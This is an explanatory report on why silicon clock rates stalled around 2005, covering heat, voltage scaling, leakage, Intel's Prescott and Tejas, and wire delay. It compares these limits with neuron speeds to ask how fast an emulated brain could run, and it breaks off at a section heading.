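# Why silicon chips stopped getting faster, and what heat and signal delay mean for running a brain faster than life

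## What sets the speed of a chip and of a brain

The clock rate of a silicon chip, measured in hertz, is the number of timed steps the chip takes each second. A chip at 1 gigahertz (GHz) takes a billion steps a second. Clock rates rose for decades, from under a million steps a second in the earliest microprocessors to a few billion in the early 2000s, and have been nearly flat since about 2005. Two physical limits explain most of the plateau. Faster switching makes more heat, and past some rate the heat cannot leave the chip quickly enough. Signals also need time to cross wires and to travel to memory and back, and better cooling doesn't remove this delay. Chips have kept improving since 2005, but mostly by doing more things at once.

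Both limits also apply to brains. Neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals, work on a scale of milliseconds, while transistors work on a scale of nanoseconds. A transistor is therefore about a million times faster than a neuron, which has led people to ask whether an electronic copy of a brain could think a million times faster than a living one. To answer that, we need to know what sets the speed of a chip and of a brain, and how little those factors have in common.

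### The clock cycle

A processor consists mostly of logic gates, which combine bits, and registers, which hold them. The clock is an electrical signal that swings between a low and a high voltage at a steady rate, and one full swing is a clock cycle. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) explains that a register copies the value at its input at the instant the clock rises and holds it until the next rise. Between rises, the stored bits pass through the gates, and the result reaches the input of the next register. The lecture compares the register to a toll booth with two barriers that are never open together, so that each clock cycle lets exactly one car through.

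The new result has to arrive and settle before the clock rises again, or the next register may store the wrong value. The shortest workable cycle is therefore the sum of three delays: the time the first register takes to put out its value, the time the signal takes to get through the gates, and a short "setup" time during which the input must hold still. In one small circuit from the lecture, the sum is 10 nanoseconds, which would allow a clock of 100 million cycles a second. A large chip has many such routes, and the slowest, called the critical path, limits the clock speed for all of them. *Synchronous Timing Constraints* (2026), a set of University of Washington course slides, states that the clock period must be longer than the longest delay between any two registers.

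According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a 1.7 GHz Intel processor and a 2 GHz one could be copies of the same design. Manufacturing is uneven, so some copies have shorter delays and can run faster. Intel measured the copies and sold the faster ones at a higher price.

A clock cycle lasts one nanosecond at 1 GHz and a third of a nanosecond at 3 GHz. The total delay along the critical path, through both the gates and the wires between them, has to fit within one cycle.

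### Why each switch makes heat

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch that a voltage opens and closes. Its output wire and the inputs of the transistors it feeds together behave like a small capacitor, which stores electric charge. A 0 becomes a 1 when current has charged this capacitor to the supply voltage, and it becomes a 0 again when the charge has drained away. The capacitance, $C$, is the charge the capacitor holds per volt.

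A lecture on power from the same course at MIT OpenCourseWare traces the energy through one such round trip. Charging the capacitor to a voltage $V$ draws $CV^2$ of energy from the power supply. Half of it turns into heat during charging, in the resistance of the transistor that lets the current in. The other half stays on the capacitor and turns into heat when a second transistor drains it. The total heat doesn't depend on the resistance, so a transistor with less resistance charges the wire faster but produces the same heat per round trip.

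Multiplying by the number of round trips per second gives the dynamic power of the chip, the heat that comes from switching:

$$P = \alpha \, C \, V^2 f$$

Here $f$ is the clock rate, $C$ is now the capacitance of the whole chip, and $\alpha$, the activity, is the share of that capacitance that goes from 0 to 1 in an average cycle. The MIT lecture's example is a processor at 1 GHz with 100 million internal nodes, each with a capacitance of one femtofarad ($10^{-15}$ farad), and a supply of 1 volt. If every node makes a full round trip in every cycle, $\alpha$ is 1 and

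$$P = 1 \times (10^8 \times 10^{-15}) \times 1^2 \times 10^9 = 100 \text{ watts}$$

That is as much heat as an old-fashioned light bulb gives off, from a piece of silicon about the size of a fingernail. Most nodes in a real chip do not switch in most cycles, and with an activity of 0.1 the same processor would produce 10 watts (calculated here, not taken from a source). But real chips have reached the higher range. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introductory Digital Systems Laboratory* (2006) gives 81.8 watts for Intel's Pentium 4 at 3.06 GHz, compared with 0.5 to 1 watt for a typical chip in a cheap package without a fan.

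Voltage has the strongest effect in the formula because it is squared. According to the power lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, going from 3.3 volts to 1 volt cuts the heat by more than a factor of ten, so a circuit could be five times larger and twice as fast without producing more heat. For decades, chipmakers made similar gains with each generation of smaller transistors, under a rule known as Dennard scaling. The rule stopped holding around 2005, which forced Intel to abandon its planned successor to the Pentium 4.

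Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor that is supposedly off, made it hard to keep lowering the supply voltage as transistors shrank. A transistor starts to conduct well at a certain threshold voltage. Lowering the supply voltage slows the transistor down unless the threshold comes down too, and leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. The insulating layer under the transistor's control terminal had also become thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. A single transistor leaks very little, but a chip has billions. Manufacturers later reshaped the transistor into a tall fin with the control terminal wrapped around three sides. This cut the leakage through switched-off transistors by a factor of ten or more, though the lecture says only that it solved the problem "for now".

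Designers can also lower the activity, for instance by freezing the inputs of modules whose outputs the chip won't use, or by slowing the clock when the chip is idle. These methods save a lot of energy in a phone, but they help much less in a circuit that has useful work to do in every cycle, which is the kind that matters for speed.

### Latency, throughput and serial depth

"Faster" can mean lower latency or higher throughput. Latency is the time from the start of an operation to its result, and throughput is the amount of work finished per second. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture illustrates the difference with a washer that takes 30 minutes and a dryer that takes 60. Someone who finishes each load of laundry before starting the next completes a load every 90 minutes, and each load takes 90 minutes. Someone who washes the second load while the first is drying completes a load every 60 minutes,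 which raises throughput by half. In the lecture's version, however, the loads move in lockstep, so the washing stage has to last as long as the drying stage, and latency rises by a third to 120 minutes.

Parallel hardware mostly increases throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time. Ten washers and ten dryers can do ten times as much laundry as one of each, but each shirt still takes just as long to wash and dry. Whether parallel hardware can also shorten a single job depends on the job's serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

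Take the sum of a thousand numbers. It requires 999 additions, but with enough adders one can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, and be done in ten rounds. The work is 999 and the depth is only 10. Now take a treasure hunt with a thousand clues, each of which gives the location of the next. The work is about the same, the depth is a thousand, and extra searchers are no use. However many processors a machine has, the time it takes is at least

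$$\text{serial depth} \times \text{latency of one step}$$

and so a deep problem gets faster only if the steps do.

The 2025 paper *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* applies this distinction between work and depth, which comes from complexity theory, to machine learning. It lists several problems that its authors consider inherently serial, including cellular automata (grids of cells that update step by step according to their neighbours), the simulation of physical systems, and decisions that each depend on the outcome of the last. For many such problems, the claim that no shortcut exists rests on a conjecture that most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

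Real programs mix work that splits up well with work that doesn't. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in production computing went on data management housekeeping, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a dedicated machine might halve the share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size. Because the housekeeping seemed to be sequential, it alone would limit any parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential speed rose nearly as much.

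The modern formula, known as Amdahl's law, puts the same argument in general form. If a share $p$ of a task can run in parallel on $N$ processors and the rest cannot, the gain in speed is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/N}$$

Saylor Academy gives an example in which 95% of a task can run in parallel. Suppose the task takes 20 hours on one processor, one hour of which is serial work. Ten processors cut the time to 2.9 hours, a speedup of about 7. A hundred cut it to just under 1.2 hours, a speedup of about 17, and a thousand cut it to 61 minutes, a speedup of 19.6. The speedup can never exceed 20, because the serial hour remains however many processors are added.

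The real speedup is lower still, because the formula assumes the parallel part can be split without overhead. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory would take 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because their memory accesses would conflict.

Amdahl's limit matters less when people use a bigger computer for a bigger problem, as they usually do. If the serial part still takes one hour and the parallel part grows, a thousand processors can do in the same 20 hours what would take one processor about 19,000 hours. Specialists call this weak scaling, as opposed to strong scaling, which means finishing one fixed problem sooner. Weak scaling works well for weather models and similar problems, but it is little help in running a model of one particular brain faster than life, because a brain has a fixed size.

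### The brain's figures

A neuron signals to others with a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike runs down a long fibre, the axon, and crosses to other neurons at junctions called synapses. An axon conducts differently from a copper wire. As Castelvecchi describes in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, the signal opens channels in the axon's membrane, ions pass through and change the voltage nearby, and that change opens the next channels along, like a row of falling dominoes. Thinner axons would save space and energy, but axons already seem to be about as thin as they can usefully get, because the channels also open at random, and in a much thinner axon a single stray opening would often set off a false spike.

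The usual estimate for the number of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence doesn't support that much precision and that the true number could be anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. Nothing below depends on the difference. The number of synapses is usually estimated to be on the order of $10^{14}$ (a hundred trillion), or somewhat more than a thousand per neuron.

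Average firing rates are low, about one spike a second, while the fastest neurons reach nearly a thousand. The forum essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the average at about 0.5 per second for each synapse, the top speed of a spike along an axon at about 100 metres per second, and the brain's power at about 10 watts. (It is a long piece by a writer on computing rather than a paper in neuroscience, so these are best read as orders of magnitude. Other common estimates of the power run to 20 watts.)

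These figures give the brain's throughput. Call the delivery of one spike across one synapse to one receiving neuron a synaptic event. With $10^{14}$ synapses and about one spike a second at each, the brain handles around $10^{14}$ synaptic events every second. Divided into 10 watts, that leaves $10^{-13}$ joules for each event, and the true figure must be lower, because the same 10 watts also keep the cells alive. In the MIT example above, one node going up and down once costs $10^{-15}$ joules, so the energy of a synaptic event would pay for about a hundred such round trips. That is not many. A digital circuit that multiplies two small numbers typically has thousands of transistors. (This arithmetic comes from no source and is good to a factor of ten at best.)

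### A million times faster, part for part

The claim that electronics is a million times faster than the brain is based on two ratios, both in *Brain Efficiency*. The last row of the table is signal speed multiplied by the length of a tick.

| | Brain | Chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks per second | about 1,000 (peak firing rate) | about 1 billion (1 GHz) | 1 million |
| Signal speed | up to 100 metres per second | about 150 million metres per second (half the speed of light) | 1.5 million |
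| Distance covered in one tick | about 10 cm | about 15 cm | roughly equal |

A chip's clock rate and signal speed exceed a brain's by about the same factor, so a signal travels about as far in one tick of a chip as in one tick of a brain, roughly the width of a human brain. An electronic brain of natural size could therefore in principle run at a chip's clock rate without its signals falling behind, but only if they travelled at half the speed of light. Signals on an ordinary chip are a good deal slower.

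The idea is much older than the essay. In his chapter *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart, one of the psychologists who revived the study of neural networks, also compares neurons, which operate in milliseconds, with computer components, which operate in nanoseconds, and finds the components faster by a factor of $10^6$.

This is a fair enough comparison of parts, although the ratio depends on the figures chosen. Using the average firing rate instead of the peak would make it a billion. The ratio is misleading for whole systems, because a neuron and a processor do very different amounts of work in one tick. A neuron combines the inputs from all its synapses at once. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) granted that electronic switches were a million times faster than neural ones, but thought the lack of connections was a much more serious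 problem for artificial systems. They noted that a neuron can connect to thousands of others, while on the conventional chips of their day one output rarely fed even six inputs. Rumelhart puts the number of a neuron's connections as high as 100,000 in some parts of the brain.

A small calculation (again unsourced) shows how much this matters. A single 1 GHz processor that handled one synaptic event per cycle and never waited for memory would process $10^9$ events per second. The brain produces $10^{14}$ per second, so simulating one second of brain activity would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, even though the processor's parts are a million times faster than neurons. A hundred thousand such processors could match the brain's speed if they passed spikes to one another instantly. They can't, and that delay causes most of the difficulty of simulating brains on computers.

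### The hundred-step argument

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons have a basic computing time of a few milliseconds, so the computer scientist Jerome Feldman and colleagues reasoned that the brain does these tasks in about a hundred serial steps. The best AI programs of the time took millions of steps to do the same tasks and were far less general.

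If the chain of steps is so short, the brain's power has to come from a huge number of neurons working on the problem at once. Rumelhart adopted the argument as a rule for theories of the mind. Under this rule, an explanation of how people perceive, retrieve a memory or understand a sentence should not require more than about a hundred elementary operations in sequence.

According to the 1987 report, a neuron can send only a few bits to another in a single step, so complicated structures cannot pass from neuron to neuron, and knowledge must lie mainly in the pattern of connections. The report also describes a limit on how much the brain can do in parallel. The eye sends its signals on through more than a million cells, and a method that used a separate neuron for every pair of them would need a trillion neurons, more than the whole brain has.

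The figure of a hundred steps is approximate. It assumes about 5 milliseconds per step, and with 1-millisecond steps the same half-second would hold 500. It is also an upper bound, because the brain may not use every step available. Neither point weakens the argument much, since even 500 is tiny beside the millions of steps in the old programs. More importantly, the argument covers only what people do in about a second or less. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for around 700,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, and if each thought depends on the one before, many of those steps may have to happen one after another. Faster parts would make the most difference here, because extra neurons would do little to shorten such a chain.

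Raising the clock rate makes the chain of steps run faster, but every switch then happens more often, and the heat goes up at least in proportion. Packing the parts closer together shortens the wires, but the same heat then has to escape through a smaller surface. Spreading the parts out makes them easier to cool, but signals then have further to go. Heat and delay therefore both limit any machine that has to take its steps in order, whether it is a desktop processor or an electronic copy of a brain, and one needs to know which limit it reaches first.

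## Intel's cancelled Pentium 4 successor: how heat stopped the rise of clock rates

In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's head of processor architecture, predicted that a microprocessor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz. Intel's new Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz. The forecast was less wild than it looks now, because Intel's 1989 forecast for 2000, a little over 250 MHz, had turned out to be far too low (Gelsinger, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, 2001). But Gelsinger also calculated that if the trends of the previous thirty years continued, Intel's chips would draw a prohibitive amount of power. He warned that if designs did not change, chips would match a nuclear reactor for heat by about 2010 and the sun's surface five years later (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001).

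Intel kept promising high clock rates in public. In February 2002 it showed a Pentium 4 running at 4 GHz and said there were good signs that the chip's Netburst design could reach "the 10 GHz space". Shimpi (2002), in *Intel Developer Forum Spring 2002*, was not very impressed, because the chip was liquid cooled and ran only a program that displayed its frequency. That September Intel's engineers ran another heavily cooled Pentium 4 steadily at 4.1 GHz, then raised the clock rate until the machine crashed. *Intel Developer Forum Fall 2002* (Shimpi, 2002) gives the last reading as 4.684 GHz, which Intel's press release rounded up to a new record of 4.7 GHz. The chips on sale were slower. In November 2002 Intel launched a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4, the first commercial microprocessor to reach 3 billion cycles a second.

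### Prescott and Tejas

In early 2004 Intel released Prescott, a Pentium 4 made with its new 90-nanometre process. (The number labels the manufacturing generation and roughly indicated the size of the smallest features.) According to AnandTech, Intel expected this design to reach 5 GHz and its descendants to come close to 10 GHz. Prescott reached 3.8 GHz after numerous revisions.

Prescott ran hot. Intel's specification for a 2.8 GHz version gives 89 watts, from a 112-square-millimetre chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Stakes Its Vision of the PC Future with 775 Launch* reported a rating of 115 watts for the 3.6 GHz version, and the 3.8 GHz version had the same rating. Spread over the chip's area, 115 watts is a heat flux of about 103 watts per square centimetre. AnandTech's sources estimated that 35 to 50% of the power was leakage, which did no computing.

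Intel planned to follow Prescott in 2005 with Tejas and a server chip of the same design called Jayhawk, but it cancelled both in May 2004. A spokesman told eWeek that the two chips were unnecessary because Intel could now bring forward its dual-core chips, which have two complete processors on one piece of silicon. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that the dual-core chips had been moved up by 12 to 18 months, and attributed the change to problems with power consumption and with making high-frequency chips at 90 nanometres. Nathan Brookwood, an analyst, wondered whether Intel had switched because multicore looked better or because "the other path was looking worse". Later that month the New York Times reported that Intel had admitted to hitting a "thermal wall", as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors*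 (2004).

Heat is the more convincing explanation, because Intel also gave up a faster version of the existing Pentium 4. VEGAS Creative Software's *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*, a reposted news report, describes how Intel cancelled a 4 GHz model later in 2004 and offered a 3.8 GHz chip with twice the on-chip memory instead. The plan to sell dual-core chips in 2005 gave Intel no reason to forgo an extra 5% of clock speed on a chip that already existed. An analyst in InternetNews' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* made a similar point about Intel's president, Paul Otellini, who denied that the 90-nanometre process had a power problem but had also spoken of "hitting a power wall".

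Intel had already committed itself to multicore chips in September 2004, when Otellini promised in a speech to deliver dual-core chips for desktops, laptops and servers in 2005 and said that all of Intel's future designs would be multicore (Otellini, 2004, *Keynote Transcript*). He described the change as a move from "how many chips in a computer to how many computers in a chip".

### Dennard scaling

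Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors and raising clock rates for thirty years without hitting this limit. The reason is a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. It applies when every dimension of a transistor and its voltages shrink by the same factor $S$, typically about 1.4 per generation, which halves the transistor's area.

The capacitance of the transistor's control terminal is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. The area falls by a factor of $S^2$ and the thickness by a factor of $S$, so the capacitance falls by a factor of $S$.

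The charge needed to switch the next transistor is capacitance times voltage, so it falls by a factor of $S^2$. The current that delivers this charge falls only by a factor of $S$. Switching therefore takes $1/S$ as long as before, and the clock rate can rise by a factor of $S$.

The heat from one transistor is proportional to $CV^2f$, as the last section showed, so it changes by

$$\frac{1}{S} \times \frac{1}{S^2} \times S = \frac{1}{S^2}$$

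But $S^2$ times as many transistors now fit into each square millimetre, so the two factors cancel and the heat per unit of area stays the same. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) states that in every generation, a chip could double in complexity and run at a higher clock rate for the same power and cost.

The cancellation depends on lowering the voltage, because heat rises with the square of the voltage. If everything else shrinks and the voltage stays the same, each transistor produces as much heat as before at a clock rate $S$ times higher, but $S^2$ times as many transistors fit in the same area. Heat per area then doubles with each generation. The increase can be even larger, because smaller transistors at an unchanged voltage get faster by a factor of $S^2$ rather than $S$. *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (Kogge, 2011) shows in a table of scaling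 rules that using all of that speed multiplies the heat per area by $S^3$.

The table below applies these rules to a chip that starts at 100 watts per square centimetre, about the power density of Prescott. The figures were calculated for this report using $S = \sqrt{2}$. They ignore leakage and assume that the same share of transistors switches in each cycle.

| Generations of shrinking | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage fixed, clock fixed | Voltage fixed, clock up 1.4 times each generation | Voltage fixed, clock doubles each generation |
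|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 140 | 200 | 280 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 3 | 100 | 280 | 800 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

Voltages had stood still once before, at 5 volts through the 1980s and into the early 1990s, because the systems around the chips ran at 5 volts. According to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, the industry could keep the voltage that high because it was moving to CMOS, a new kind of circuit that used roughly a tenth of the power of the older kind. From the mid-1990s, voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre generation, after which it barely fell.

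That rule of thumb would have put a 90-nanometre chip at 0.9 volts. Intel's specification for the 2.8 GHz Prescott gives 1.287 to 1.400 volts. Because heat rises with the square of the voltage, each switch in Prescott made between 2 and 2.4 times as much heat as it would have at 0.9 volts (calculated from these voltages, not a published figure).

### Why the voltage stopped falling

The supply voltage can't fall far unless the threshold voltage falls too, and lowering the threshold voltage makes leakage rise exponentially. Making transistors smaller doesn't change the rate of that rise.

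When a transistor is off, an energy barrier keeps most electrons from crossing. But electrons in warm silicon have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. Lowering the barrier lets exponentially more of them through. How quickly this leakage grows depends on the thermal voltage, $kT/q$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $q$ the charge of an electron. At room temperature the thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts, so leakage in an ideal transistor grows tenfold for each $2.3 \times 26 = 60$ millivolts taken off the threshold voltage. Real transistors need somewhat more, up to about 100 millivolts. In an example from the paper by Horowitz and colleagues, cutting leakage a hundredfold requires raising the threshold by roughly 160 millivolts, or 80 millivolts for each factor of ten.

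Dennard scaling halves all voltages every two generations. Lowering a transistor's threshold from 320 to 160 millivolts multiplies its leakage by a hundred, while the number of transistors per area quadruples. Shrinking the transistors does not offset this, because the thermal voltage depends only on temperature. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Dennard noted the problem in his original paper, but for a long time thresholds were high enough that leakage did not matter.

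Current also leaked through the insulator, which has to get thinner under the rule as well. By 2004 the most critical layers were five or six atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of the New York Times report. The summary quotes Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, as saying that "classical scaling is dead."

It seems wrong to blame Prescott's failure on leakage alone, though AnandTech called leakage a "circuit killing monster" and held it responsible for much of the failure. In the account of Horowitz and colleagues, designers deliberately let leakage rise because this kept total power down. For any required speed, a designer can choose a high supply voltage with a high threshold voltage, which wastes energy in switching, or a lower supply with a low threshold, which wastes it in leakage. Total power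 is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, and it hardly changes anywhere between 20 and 100%. Prescott's leakage was 35 to 50% of its total power, or 54 to 100% of its switching power, which is high but within that range. A higher threshold would have cut the leakage, but the chip would then have needed a higher supply voltage to run at the same clock rate, and it would have been about as hot.

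### Clocks that outran the transistors

Heat per area rose thirtyfold instead of staying constant, according to Horowitz and colleagues, even while voltages were falling roughly as the rule required. This happened mainly because designers raised clock rates faster than shrinking alone would have allowed. Clock rates roughly doubled with each generation, while basic gates sped up by much less. Designers made up the difference with better circuits and deeper pipelines, which divide the work into shorter stages so that less has to happen in each cycle.

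According to Gelsinger's figures, clock rates rose fiftyfold in the 1990s. Better manufacturing multiplied them by about 13, and design by another 4. Features shrank from 1 micrometre to 0.18 over the same period, a factor of 5.6, and under Dennard's rule clock rates would have risen by only that factor.

Part of the rise in clock rates came from dividing work into shorter pipeline stages, which could not continue indefinitely. Each stage adds overhead, and eventually the stages do too little work to justify it. A chip that already runs hot also has no room for more heat when voltage stops falling from one generation to the next. Prescott had both problems. Its pipeline had more than 30 stages, and the extra stages and the circuits that drove signals across the chip used additional power.

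### What a higher clock costs

A chip can often run faster than its rated speed at a higher voltage, which drives more current through each transistor and so charges the next capacitor sooner. Near the top of a chip's range, raising the clock rate by 20% takes roughly 20% more voltage. Power is proportional to $V^2 f$, so if the voltage $V$ has to rise in step with the clock rate $f$, power grows with the cube of the clock rate.

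For ordinary chips, growth with the cube of the clock rate is an upper estimate of how steeply power rises. At low clock rates the voltage is already as low as it can go, so power grows only in proportion to the clock rate. Between these extremes, the extra energy needed for a small gain in speed rises steeply. In calculations by Horowitz and colleagues for a simple 90-nanometre gate, it is about 60 times as high at a supply voltage of 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

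Prescott's rated power did not rise with anything like the cube of its clock rate. From 2.8 to 3.6 GHz, the clock rate rose by 29% and the rated power by only 37%, from 84 to 115 watts. But the ratings are a poor test of this relationship, because each covers many individual chips and Intel sold the better chips at high clock rates. Tom's Hardware's *3.8 GHz P4-570 and E0 Stepping To End Intel's Performance Crisis* reported that Intel would sell the same 3.4 GHz model in 115-watt and 84-watt versions, and warned buyers to pick the right one.

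Assume the cube holds and take a processor whose clock, voltage and power are all 1. Its designer can either make it 20% faster or replace it with two copies that are each 20% slower. (The example is made up, but it is the choice Intel faced in 2004.)

| | Clock and voltage | Power | Work per second, if it splits evenly | Speed on one chain of dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original core | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
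| One faster core | 1.2 | 1.73 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Two slower cores | 0.8 | 1.02 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The faster core uses 73% more power than the original chip for 20% more speed. The two slower cores together do 60% more work for almost no extra power, so they are the better choice for anyone who pays for electricity and has many separate tasks. But if each step of a job depends on the one before, the second core sits idle and the job takes 25% longer than on the original chip. By Amdahl's law, two thirds of a program has to run in parallel for the two slow cores to match the single fast one.

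Intel also argued that adding a second processor was a better use of transistors than enlarging a single one. Intel engineer Fred Pollack had observed that a new processor design typically took twice the area of the old one and delivered 1.4 times the performance. Shekhar Borkar, also of Intel, thought that spending those transistors on a second processor could raise performance by 70 to 80% instead of 40%. AnandTech objected that the 40% gain came across a wide range of programs without rewriting, while the larger gain was easy to get in only a few programs and would take large investments in software for the rest.

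Adding cores did not bring back Dennard scaling either. With the voltage and clock rate fixed, power still rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation (second column of figures in the scaling table), because the number of transistors doubles while the energy of each switch falls only by a factor of 1.4. A designer can slow the clock to fit more cores within the power limit, but once the voltage has reached its minimum, slowing the cores further no longer saves energy per operation.

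### Better cooling

The heat limit of 2004 was partly a matter of money, since a better cooler could have removed more heat. AnandTech thought that expensive cooling was out of the question for home computers, where margins were thin. According to Lipsky (2014), in *ISSCC Keynote*, Horowitz said in a speech ten years later that the industry had hit its power limit in the mid-2000s, at about 100 watts for desktops and servers. That is roughly what a metal heat sink and a fan could remove at a price people would pay.

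Better coolers have since raised the limit, but slowly. The semiconductor industry's 2013 roadmap, as Kogge tabulates it, lists a maximum of 50 watts per square centimetre for 2000, 96 for 2010 and 173 for 2022, a 3.5-fold rise in 22 years.

An air-cooled chip can give off 100 watts per square centimetre only because a metal plate on top of it, the heat spreader, carries the heat sideways to fins with a much larger surface. Water is far better than air at carrying heat away. A litre a minute that warms up by 10 degrees takes away about 700 watts. With a good flow of water, the harder part is to get the heat out of the silicon in the first place. The transistors sit on one face of a slab about 0.7 millimetres thick, and the heat leaves through the other. At 100 watts per square centimetre, the far face is about 5 degrees cooler than the transistors, which is harmless. At 1,000 it is 54 degrees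 cooler, and that uses up most of the range between a cool room and a chip that is too hot to work. In-chip microfluidic cooling gets around this by running liquid through fine channels in the silicon itself. If 0.1 millimetres of silicon remains between the transistors and the liquid, the difference at 1,000 watts per square centimetre drops to about 8 degrees. (These are calculations for a silicon conductivity of 130 watts per metre per degree. They leave out the step from the silicon into the liquid, so a real cooler does worse.)

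Suppose a cooler could remove ten times as much heat as Prescott's. Under the cube law, ten times the power allows a clock $\sqrt[3]{10} = 2.15$ times higher, or about 8 GHz instead of 3.8. A hundred times the power allows one 4.6 times higher. Prescott couldn't have reached even 8 GHz, because the voltage would also have to rise by a factor of 2.15, to around 3 volts, across an insulator only a few atoms thick. Better cooling does much more for throughput. If ten times the heat can be removed, a chip can run ten times as many transistors in the same area at the same clock and voltage, for instance in stacked layers.

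Overclockers, who push processors past their rated speed for sport, have tested how much cooling alone can raise clock rates. A Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx set the current record in May 2026 by running one core of an Intel Core i9-14900KF at 9,206 MHz, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*. The chip was cooled with liquid helium, which boils at −269 °C. Record-setters pick the best chip out of dozens or even hundreds, and only one core has to hold the frequency briefly. The previous record, 9,118 MHz, had stood for more than two years, and using helium instead of the usual nitrogen brought a gain of 1%.

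Extreme cold also reduces leakage, since the thermal voltage falls in proportion to the absolute temperature. At the boiling point of nitrogen, an ideal transistor would need only about 15 millivolts to cut its leakage current tenfold, instead of 60 at room temperature. In principle, a designer could then lower the threshold and supply voltages considerably, but only in a chip built for the cold. The 14900KF is a desktop part with its thresholds set for room temperature. *9206 MHz* (Hofer, 2026) reports that no commercially available processor has ever run faster than the 14900KF. Intel's 2002 figure of 10 GHz is still out of reach, even for a single core in liquid helium.

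### What has still made single chains faster

Out of the box, the 14900KF reaches at most 6 GHz, in short bursts on its best cores. This is close to the highest clock that desktop buyers can get in 2026. It is about 60% above the 3.8 GHz that Prescott reached more than twenty years ago. The 2013 roadmap's forecast of 6.2 GHz for 2024 was much more accurate than Gelsinger's.

Some of that 60% came from better materials. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* describes how manufacturers redesigned the control terminal in 2007 and replaced its insulator with one based on hafnium. The new insulator can be thicker for the same electrical effect, so fewer electrons tunnel through it. Manufacturers were also stretching the silicon crystal slightly by 2004, which lets electrons move with less resistance, and AnandTech reported speed gains of up to 35% for the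 same power. Neither technique changes the 60 millivolts, and the supply voltage has stayed near 1 volt. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) summarises an argument by the researchers Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon that only a switch with different physics could lower that voltage decisively.

Processors also do more in each cycle than they used to. AnandTech measured 0.6 to 0.8 instructions per cycle for video encoding on the chips of its day, and cited studies that put the realistic ceiling for a sophisticated processor at a little over 2. Designers have narrowed such gaps with larger on-chip memories, better guesses about which way a program will branch, and circuits that look ahead for instructions that don't depend on unfinished ones. If performance grows with the square root of area, as Pollack observed, a core three times as fast at the same clock rate needs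 nine times the area.

Most of these methods find independent steps or cut the time a processor spends waiting. When each addition needs the result of the last and the data is already at hand, only a faster adder helps. Prescott's two simplest adders ran at twice the clock rate of the rest of the chip, 7.6 GHz in the 3.8 GHz model, so that a result could go straight into the next addition. According to AnandTech, they stayed cool because they signalled with voltage swings of only about 0.2 volts. But they needed fast transistors, which leak current, and they raised the supply voltage for the whole chip. They also had to be very small, because a signal on a chip doesn't get far in the 0.13 nanoseconds that a cycle lasts at 7.6 GHz.

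## A signal crossing a chip: how wires and memory limit serial speed

One cycle of a 5 GHz clock lasts 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In that time, light travels 6 centimetres through empty space, while a signal on a chip's long wires travels about 3 millimetres. A large chip is several times wider than that, so a result takes several cycles to travel from one corner to another. Fetching data from main memory takes much longer, around 400 cycles. When a chain of dependent steps must repeatedly wait for such transfers, the transfer time limits its speed, whatever the clock rate.

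### Why a long wire is slow

A wire on a chip is a strip of metal, usually less than a micrometre wide, with other wires close by on every side. It has resistance because it is thin, and capacitance because it and its neighbours act like the plates of a capacitor. Changing the far end from 0 to 1 means charging the whole strip, and the charge for the far end has to pass through the resistance of everything before it.

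Let $r$ be the wire's resistance per millimetre and $c$ its capacitance per millimetre. A short piece of length $dx$, at a distance $x$ from the start, has a capacitance of $c\,dx$, and its charge arrives through a resistance of $rx$. Resistance times capacitance is a time. Adding up these times along a wire of length $L$ gives, to a good approximation, the delay:

$$t = \int_0^L r x \, c \, dx = \tfrac{1}{2} \, r c L^2$$

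A wire twice as long needs twice the charge, on average through twice the resistance, and so takes four times as long.

*Clock Rate versus IPC* (Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, 2000) calculated $r$ and $c$ for a series of manufacturing processes, based on the semiconductor industry's roadmap. For the thick wires at the top of a 180-nanometre chip, the generation of the first Pentium 4, $r$ is 36 ohms per millimetre and $c$ is 0.27 picofarads per millimetre. Putting these values into the formula gives a delay of 5 picoseconds over 1 millimetre, 490 over 10 and nearly 2,000 over 20, a distance light would cover in 67 picoseconds.

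### Repeaters

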